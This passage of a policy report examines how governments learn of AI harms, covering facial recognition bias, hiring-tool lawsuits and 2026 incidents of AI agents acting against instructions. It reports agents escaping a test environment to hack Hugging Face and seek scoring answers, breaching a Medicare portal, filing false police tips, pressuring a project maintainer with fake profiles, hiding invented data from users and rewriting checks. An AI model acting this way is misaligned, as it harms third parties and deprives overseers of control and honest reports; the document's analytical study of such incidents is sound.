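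| Ofcom | No general duty | Transparency reports from some large services | Complaints and demands for information |
| Coroners | None | None | Evidence from families, police and, for some child deaths, Ofcom |

### Where does the security line fall?

The UK institute's security remit includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse but leaves out chatbots that encourage self-harm, which were not on Peter Kyle's list. The images are included because making them is a crime, which gives the police an offender to pursue. A child may die after a chatbot encourages self-harm, but such a case may involve only a faulty product and its user.

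The same difference exists in reporting law. US law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The UK's Online Safety Act provides for similar reports to the National Crime Agency. Both countries therefore accept that companies can report a very sensitive harm case by case. Neither has created an equivalent for self-harm, where it is harder to decide what counts and the evidence is often a private conversation about someone's health.

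A security institute could still take an interest in self-harm without calling it a crime. The UK institute already studies emotional dependence on chatbots, so its staff could use reports of actual cases. In the United States, the most likely basis for such an interest is the term "public safety," which NIST's plans do not define, though officials may reserve it for threats to many people at once.

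The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a good reason not to exclude chatbots even on that narrow reading. Within two days, OpenAI had sent a more sycophantic version of one model to users across ChatGPT. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, a fault of this kind could reach a very large number of people already in danger, without an attacker, a criminal or any damage to a computer system. Officials who would treat a contaminated medicine as a public safety problem would struggle to explain why this was not one.

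The US centre would still have to ask for the reports, since its October 2026 request would rarely cover a chatbot that flatters its users. The simplest change would be to request a report whenever a company withdraws a model update because it endangered users. OpenAI could have filed such a report in April 2025 without disclosing any conversations.

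## Who is told when an AI system discriminates?

Discrimination by an AI system is harder for its victims to notice than dangerous advice from a chatbot. A person turned down by a hiring tool sees only their own rejection, and the bias appears only when someone compares the results of many applicants. Even so, British and American regulators learn about discrimination mostly from complaints, and neither institute asks for reports of it. When Peter Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's work in February 2025, he named two government programmes that were dealing with it, but people could not report cases to either.

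### Where Britain sent the problem

The first programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a grant competition. It gave over £465,000 to four projects, each of which tried to find and reduce bias in a particular use of AI (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025). Entries had closed on 13 December 2023 (Innovate UK Business Connect, *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2023), so Kyle was relying on a competition that had taken no new entrants for 14 months. It ended in March 2025, within weeks of his statement.

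For one of the projects, the software company Coefficient Systems generated near-identical CVs that differed only in the applicant's name and asked nine language models to rank them, repeating the test 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, and which group they favoured depended on the job. One model favoured women for a post in human resources and men for one in senior software engineering. Neither a rejected applicant nor an employer looking at a single ranking could have spotted this bias.

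King's College London examined a model being trialled to predict cardiac arrest in hospital patients. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the researchers found that the model performed worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. DSIT wrote that all four projects found some bias. But the money paid for research and tools, and the department described no way for a company or a member of the public to report a case of bias.

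The second programme covered AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that buyers can trust them. This work continued after the challenge ended, and in September 2025 the department published a plan to expand the market for independent assurance, with an £11 million fund. However, an auditor normally reports to the paying client, who does not generally have to report a finding of bias to the government.

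### A biased algorithm in the police database

When Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, the Home Office had known for almost a year about bias in a system used by police forces across the country.

British police can compare a face from CCTV or a phone with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, scores each stored photograph for its similarity to the face and returns the best matches above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

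The Home Office commissioned a facial recognition test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how it used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not, so any match in the second group was false.

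The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, followed by the share that returned a false match when the person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: White | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
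| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for an Asian volunteer was 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a White one. The exact ratio is unreliable because searches for White volunteers returned very few false matches, but the gap is far too large to be chance. At 0.7 the ratio falls to about four, but many more people of every group are wrongly matched, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how many people the bias could harm.

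A false match directly affects someone whose photograph the police already hold and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the CCTV image. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory also estimated the effect if each group's share of police searches matched its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, but about 1% of the arrests. Part of that gap comes from the test database, which held far more Black women than a typical set of police photographs would.

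The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to say which threshold the police use, but the Home Office said that at the police's setting the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is about 0.8 or lower, where the large differences appear.

#### Who knew, and when

Sarah Jones, the policing minister, gave most of the government's dates in a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (2026). Together with other accounts, they give this sequence:

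- March 2024: the Home Office receives the first findings.
- September 2024: police chiefs learn of the bias.
- October 2024: Home Office ministers learn of it.
- April 2025: the laboratory delivers its final report.
- Late November 2025: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learns of it.
- 4 December 2025: the Home Office publishes the results.

The regulator thus learned of the problem about 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The public AI Incident Database recorded the case from press coverage, linking to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black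 and Asian subjects* (2025).

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had meanwhile raised the threshold for a possible match to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of fewer leads. The increase had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey place the reversal a month after the increase, but a later inspection put both the announcement of the increase and its reversal in November 2024.

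The police probably lost some genuine matches by raising the threshold, but it is hard to tell how many. In the laboratory's test, 92% of searches still found the right person even at a threshold of 0.9, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But the test used volunteers' photographs that were mostly sharp and well posed, and CCTV images are often worse and may score lower.

#### Did the bias harm anyone?

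The test measured a risk, and finding out whether that risk had led to incidents would require counting the people police questioned or arrested after a false match. Wilding and Boffey reported that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned.

In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary about allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition errors. In the letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the committee asked how the Home Office tracked such arrests and how many there had been.

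Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Poor records may be one reason. National rules require forces to audit 1% of their facial recognition records, but figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* show that only 12 of 43 forces had audited at least that share. Another 22 sent incomplete returns or none.

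The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. These checks must prevent some errors, but inspectors found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

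### What British regulators hear about

Organisations must already report personal data breaches to the ICO, normally within 72 hours, if the breach puts people at risk. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal information. A police force that leaked its custody photographs would therefore have had three days to tell the regulator. No such deadline applied to the biased algorithm, because it was working as built and nobody had broken into it.

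The ICO can also investigate complaints and audit organisations. After learning of the police case, it raised concerns with the Home Office, and it now monitors cases in which a false match has harmed someone, according to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*. It audited five forces on their use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted at least in part. It said that checking systems for accuracy and bias, among other areas, needed urgent attention. So far the ICO has got more evidence from the audits than from any Home Office report.

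The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, which covers discrimination by employers, businesses and public bodies. It can investigate organisations and take part in court cases. In August 2025 it joined a legal challenge over facial recognition, Computer Weekly reported. Public bodies must consider equality when making decisions, but have no general duty to tell the commission when they find bias in an AI system. The commission describes itself as a strategic regulator that concentrates on the greatest risks, so it is unlikely to pursue every complaint.

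The UK government plans a new body to oversee facial recognition and enforce the rules. In November 2026, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked for more detail on the body's powers and resources (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). The new body's remit would not cover a biased CV filter.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about a hiring tool began with a complaint from one applicant, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The timing led him to believe that software had made the decision, but he couldn't tell from it why he was rejected.

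In 2021, Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency closed his complaint in November 2022 with a notice allowing him to sue, and he sued Workday in California in February 2023.

Workday argued that it was not the employer. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

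In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In July the judge ordered the company to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. Without the lawsuit, no public body would have had an obvious reason to hold the rejection figure or the customer list.

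Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions. None of these rulings decided whether the software was biased. By the summer of 2025, four years after Mobley's first complaint, the court was still working out who might have a claim.

### Who can act in the United States?

The EEOC receives complaints from workers and job applicants. Large private employers also send it yearly figures on the race and sex of their staff, but these don't cover rejected applicants or the software the employers used. The Department of Housing and Urban Development takes complaints about housing discrimination, for instance from a tenant rejected by a screening program.

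Lending is the exception, because many mortgage lenders must report the outcome of each application they receive and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects this data and can look for disparities even if no applicant has complained. The data don't show whether an algorithm made the decision, and differences in income or debt may explain some gaps. Still, this reporting comes closer to what a regulator would need to find a biased AI system than anything employers file.

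#### The order on disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He also told the employment, housing and consumer-finance agencies to review their pending cases. He argued that these rules push employers to consider race in order to avoid lawsuits, which he sees as incompatible with treating people as individuals and judging them on merit.

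The order particularly affects AI cases. People can seldom show that a company intended its software to disadvantage women, so evidence of unequal results is often the only practical way to bring a case. In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. It can still receive such complaints, but the person complaining will probably have to sue without the agency's help. Mobley's case did not depend on the agency's support, because Congress has written disparate impact into employment law and a president cannot repeal it by order.

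The order also weakens a common and reasonable defence of the security remit, which is that the US centre need not study biased hiring tools because civil rights agencies do. The president has told those agencies to stop pursuing many of the relevant cases.

#### Colorado's reporting duty

Colorado went further than any federal agency. Under its AI law, signed in May 2024, developers who learned that a high-risk system had probably caused discrimination had to tell the state attorney general about the known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination within 90 days. Organisations using such a system had the same time to report discrimination they discovered. The law covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and other important services.

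This was a true incident-reporting duty for AI discrimination, and it applied whether or not a victim noticed anything. It was due to begin in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 while they argued over whether to rewrite it. The 2024 text may therefore not describe the law now in force.

Other states have mostly taken different approaches. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep records from automated hiring systems for four years, which helps investigators once they have a reason to look. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Neither rule requires an employer to notify the government when its software discriminates.

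| Body | What organisations must report | How it learns of AI discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Personal data breaches | Complaints, audits and press coverage |
| EHRC | No general duty | Complaints, research and court cases |
| EEOC | Yearly workforce figures from large employers | Complaints from workers and applicants |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | No general duty | Complaints from tenants and buyers |
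| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Mortgage applications and outcomes | Complaints and analysis of lending data |
| Colorado attorney general | AI discrimination within 90 days, under the 2024 text | Complaints and investigations |
| UK institute and US centre | Nothing | No known programme on discrimination |

### Two meanings of "bias"

In American policy, "bias" can mean discrimination against people, as in Mobley's case, or political slant in what a model writes. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated the two very differently. Under its section on free speech and American values, NIST was to remove diversity references from the risk framework, and the US centre was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

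The change to the framework may be smaller than it sounds. The 2023 version mentions diversity and inclusion mainly when discussing the teams that manage AI risks. It separately lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the qualities of a trustworthy system. NIST could delete the references to diversity and inclusion and keep fairness on the list, though staff might well hesitate to expand work on discrimination after such an instruction.

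The centre had a firmer basis for studying political slant, because the U.S. Department of Commerce had already assigned it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks covering general ability, cost, security and political content. The political tests measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

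As with the police algorithm, the ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Four times as often" could mean 4% of answers against 1%, or 40% against 10%. The centre was measuring a tendency in the models, so it did not need to identify anyone who had been misled. It has kept testing DeepSeek's systems, and NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026.

Howard Lutnick said the 2025 results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The security argument for this is plausible, because a government that controls a widely used model's output could influence millions of people abroad. For American models, the administration said it wanted accuracy and ideological neutrality rather than what it called social engineering. A second order, signed the day the Action Plan was published, required agencies to buy only language models that met those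 standards.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the order would discourage companies from correcting discriminatory bias and so make their models less accurate and more harmful. The administration's reasons do not explain why the centre should measure one kind of bias and not the other. The method is similar for both. Coefficient Systems changed the names on CVs and counted the differences. The centre's staff could run the same test on American models with the skills they used on DeepSeek's.

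The order on neutrality also led to a reporting channel that has no equivalent for discrimination. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers of language models to give users a way to report answers that broke the new principles. A federal employee who thinks a chatbot's answer is politically slanted should therefore be able to report it.

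## Does an AI system that acts against instructions count as a security matter?

The US centre asks for reports when an AI agent goes beyond the limits set by its operator, but not when an AI system misleads or flatters people while staying within them. Both are forms of behavioural misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or operator did not intend. Peter Kyle kept such behaviour in the UK institute's remit by citing risks from the models themselves. The US centre made its request in October 2026, after AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents reached other people's systems.

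### Four incidents and how they came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a closed cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they broke into several other outside computers over five days, apparently looking for the test's answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

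OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system three weeks before that attack, but OpenAI did not find out until August. The company had asked an internal model, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

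Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes its dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message the next afternoon.

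Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the delay at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time the agent got in early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

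Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police while making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote on 18 July that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website flagged the tip as spam, so homicide detectives never received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

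The dates of the 20 visa applications are less certain. Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October that its model had submitted 19 in August and one in May, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, whereas Hoefer seems to date all 20 to 2026. Anthropic therefore reported most of the applications either five to ten weeks or more than 13 months after its model submitted them.

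| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected body heard from the developer | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 21 July; Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack | Up to 10 days |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
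| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October | Over four months for the May form |

In the two cases with long delays and firm dates, most of the time passed before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic was unaware of the police tip in Philadelphia for 72 of the 81 days. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach in Australia, then waited at least 29 more before emailing anyone. A rule requiring immediate notice would therefore have made more difference in the Medicare case than in the police case.

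Victims can also lose evidence if they are told late. TechRadar's contributor from the security company Mitiga points out that many organisations keep system logs for only 90 days. A victim that does so and is told after 83 days has a week to save its record of what the agent did. He also writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

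Anthropic told the White House and the agencies involved about its October cases, and OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. None of the accounts mentions a report to the US centre, which did not ask for such reports until 16 October.

### The UK institute's own record

One of the year's incidents happened in the UK institute's own tests, so the institute did not need a company to report it. On 4 August the institute reported that agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the model had deliberately been given internet access and was running without its cyber safeguards for the evaluation.

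In the most serious case, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project to solve the exercise. It also created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing the project.

The institute could publish a rate because it knew how many runs it had carried out. Company disclosures seldom allow this. When OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in September, it warned that they did not show how often its models behaved this way, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The institute's rate covers only one model, without safeguards, in an exercise that encouraged hacking, so it is weak evidence of how an office worker's AI assistant would behave.

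The episode also made the institute the operator, the party that sets an agent's limits and is responsible when it breaks them. If the American practices applied in Britain, the institute would notify the people its agents had targeted. But its tests can't replace reports from companies, because the Medicare breach and the false police tip both happened during work that only the developer could see.

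### How well does the US definition fit?

In filings to NIST in March 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a cybersecurity incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The October definition of a control incident deals with this problem by covering cases in which an agent broke its operator's limits without being instructed to. Most of the year's incidents meet that definition, some more clearly than others.

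The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case. OpenAI had confined the agents to a closed environment, and nobody told them to leave it or attack another company. The UK institute's tests also fit, although the agents there were allowed to use the internet, because the institute had not approved what they did to real people and organisations.

The Medicare case fits the definition only because the definition includes implicit limits. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly told the agent "no", but Services Australia set those blocks, and the definition covers limits set by the operator, OpenAI. The breach counts if OpenAI's instruction to research medical spending implicitly ruled out breaking into websites. It surely did, and OpenAI has said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

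In three other incidents, it is harder to say whether the models acted against instructions. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that a model in this position was behaving "exactly as instructed", on a false premise.

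On that reading, a developer could say that its own mistake caused the incident, not the agent. But Anthropic had instructed the models to attack targets in an exercise, not three real organisations. Its investigation also found that the models showed "biased reasoning" (a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet) and "recklessness" in pursuing the task. Both points support treating the three cases as control incidents despite the faulty setup.

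The visa applications fit the definition well, but the police tip fits it least. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy things, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A false murder tip could count as destructive, or as something Anthropic had implicitly forbidden. However, the definition also requires the action to be significant, and the tip ended up in a spam folder. It may be better described as a near-miss, because it could have wasted detectives' time if it had reached their inbox.

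### What falls outside

The definition covers some of OpenAI's six September cases, but there is at least one it may not cover. OpenAI published the cases with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its policy for disclosing such behaviour. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from April 2026 in which a group of agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent put the files on the public internet. That breached an explicit limit and would probably be a control incident.

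In another case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This case is harder to classify. Concealment weakens human oversight, but the definition protects oversight only through the policies, controls and security measures that an operator has imposed, and a false figure in a spreadsheet may breach none of them. Officials could reply that every operator implicitly forbids lying, but then almost any dishonest answer from an agent would qualify if it were significant enough.

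METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is better suited to such cases because it scores deception separately from overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved some deception and some overreach. The US definition is mainly about overreach, so an agent that lies about work it had permission to do could score high for deception without causing a control incident.

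Reward hacking in a customer's ordinary work is also hard to classify as a security matter. Suppose a business asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails ten automatic checks, and the agent rewrites the checks instead of fixing the program. The business gets broken software that passes every check. But it had allowed the agent to edit those files, and the agent did not enter a forbidden system or contact anyone outside the business. The US centre studies this kind of cheating in tests, but its request for reports is not aimed mainly at customers.

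Sycophancy fits the definition even less. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 endangered users through its replies alone. Developers can look for such faults in their own records. OpenAI has described using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for a decline in the user's mood, then judge whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT might have caused it. The search includes only conversations that users allow OpenAI to train on. Neither institute is known to have asked for the results.

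Leaving out cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden prompt probably loses the least information, because those cases may still qualify as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

| Behaviour | Control incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a closed test and enters another company's systems | Yes | It breaks the operator's limits without instruction |
| An agent gets around a website's blocks during research | Yes, in most cases | The operator implicitly forbids it |
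| An agent invents data and hides this from the user | Doubtful | It may not breach any control |
| An agent rigs the checks on a customer's program | Usually not | It has permission to edit the files |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision | No | It remains within its task |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden prompt | No | The agencies treat the action as instructed |

### Is a failed test a near-miss?

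On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had failed internal tests for deception and for staying within its authorised scope. In an earlier interview, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman had told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

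Whether such a failure counts as a near-miss depends partly on how the company ran the test. In a simulation with no route to real systems, an agent that tries to steal a file puts nobody at risk. Anthropic has taken this view of its own experiments, in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and coaxed people into disclosing confidential information. It described the results as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents. But if a test has a working internet connection and engineers stop an agent just before it enters a stranger's computer, they have had a near-miss in the ordinary sense.

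The October definition should be clearer about this. Read literally, it could include a model that exceeds its scope in a test of whether it would do so, provided the action was significant. A more sensible reading would depend on whether the company was relying on the limit that the agent broke. An agent that takes a fake password planted by engineers as bait has failed a test, but if the password was real and someone forgot to remove it, the agent has caused a control incident or a near-miss.

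On that reading, the failures that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were neither, unless the model also broke a real limit during the tests. OpenAI would therefore have had nothing to report under the October practices. Yet a developer's decision to withhold a model for deception is some of the most useful information a government could receive about that model. The public learned of the problem from a newspaper, though the US centre might have learned of it by testing the model.

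The centre could ask for a summary whenever a company delays or cancels a release because of failed tests, which would mean a few reports a year. Treating every failed test as a near-miss would be a poor solution, because OpenAI's review alone covered billions of runs and developers design many tests that their models will fail.

### Does the security label help?

The best argument for treating misalignment as a security matter is that governments responded quickly once it looked like one. The US agencies published their practices about three months after the Hugging Face attack. The White House made its own demand on 9 October, the same day Anthropic told it about the visa forms and other cases, and said it would not tolerate late reports. By contrast, no federal agency is known to have asked chatbot companies for prompt reports of self-harm since Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August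 2025.

The label also led companies to search more widely. Anthropic began reviewing its test records in July, starting with cybersecurity evaluations, and screened 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. It later looked for milder cases in which Claude had interacted with real websites in unintended ways, and found the government forms and the police tip. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", so it might never have looked for them without the more serious incidents. But the review covered tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, so it was poorly suited to finding ordinary conversations in which Claude misled a user.

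Critics of the security framing can point to a German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked in the spring. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA, the company explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, so the distinction between security incidents and other incidents had given OpenAI a reason to stay silent. After the story came out, OpenAI promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach, and it published its framework later that month.

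The October definition would probably have covered the wiki incident, since agents that take over someone's website have gone well beyond a normal task. The definition is therefore wider than the test OpenAI had been using, and the US centre does recognise incidents other than break-ins.

Australia's response to the Medicare breach suggests another drawback of treating such incidents as security matters. Services Australia told the country's cyber intelligence agency five days after OpenAI's email, but Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear until nine days after it. When a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief replied that they had initially dealt with the breach "from a cyber incident perspective". That was reasonable for a team trying to protect a government website, but fixing the vulnerability does not explain why an agent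 researching medical spending used it, and specialists in AI behaviour were among the last to hear.

Some evidence also suggests that milder signs come before serious breaches. Anthropic said it had already described weaker forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. A government that collected only serious breaches would have missed these signs, although it could have read about them in the cards. Because the signs came from the company's own assessments of its models, they are weak evidence that flattery or concealed mistakes in consumer products would have warned anyone of the events of 2026.

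The case for collecting consumer incidents is stronger if it doesn't depend on their predicting security incidents. A customer who relies on financial data that a model invented is harmed whether or not the same model later breaks into a government website. Treating AI incidents as a security matter has been effective at bringing agents' break-ins to officials' attention, but it gives officials little reason to ask about harms like this customer's.

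OpenAI may report more than the US centre has requested. Its framework includes attempts to evade oversight, applies to products already in use and does not require any harm. The company also said it was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. If it uses its own criteria for those incidents, officials could start receiving reports of deception that involve no break-in.

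## What share of recorded AI incidents lies outside a security remit?

Between 38% and 79% of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database from February to July 2026 lie outside a security remit. The range is wide because it is unclear whether the institutes would treat most deepfakes, or AI agents that destroy their users' files, as security matters. Neither institute is known to publish an incident count, so an estimate has to rely on public databases, which draw mostly on press reports.

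### Three public records

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm or near-harm from anyone. Editors review the submissions, search for further cases and combine reports about the same event into one numbered incident. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's slides for NIST. It hosts several classification schemes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none covers every incident in the database.

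The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is meant to fill that gap. It uses a language model to sort about 1,600 incidents by cause, type of harm and severity, based on reports in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker collects no cases of its own. The initiative says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative because reporting is voluntary and some labels will be wrong.

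The OECD's monitor uses software both to scan the world's mainstream news every day and to label each event's type of harm. By November 2026 it listed about 18,900 events, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Its total also includes hazards, which are similar to near-misses, so it had not necessarily found ten times as much harm.

### Sorting the 2026 records

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, divided the 148 incidents added from May to July into ten groups in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). He had divided the previous three months' 109 incidents into eleven similar groups in an earlier roundup. He placed each incident in only one group, so the two sets can be added together. The estimate leaves out the roundup for August to October, which the database posted on 6 November.

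The classification in the table's last column is this reference's own, not Atherton's. "Inside" covers cyber-attacks, weapons, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, all of which Peter Kyle mentioned when he renamed the UK institute.

| Type of incident | February–April | May–July | Total | Security remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 49 | Inside |
| Cyber-attacks and other hostile use | 5 | Counted with agents | 5 | Inside |
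| False material in courts, policy and journalism | 10 | 19 | 29 | Outside |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 | 25 | Outside |
| Chatbot harm to users and others | 9 | 11 | 20 | Outside |
| Policing, public services and civil rights | 7 | 8 | 15 | Outside |
| Jobs, pricing, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 | 8 | Outside |
| Political manipulation | 16 | 25 | 41 | Disputed |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 | Disputed |
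| Sexual imagery and harassment | 11 | 12 | 23 | Disputed |
| Agents' failures, with cyber-attacks from May | 7 | 11 | 18 | Disputed |
| All incidents | 109 | 148 | 257 | |

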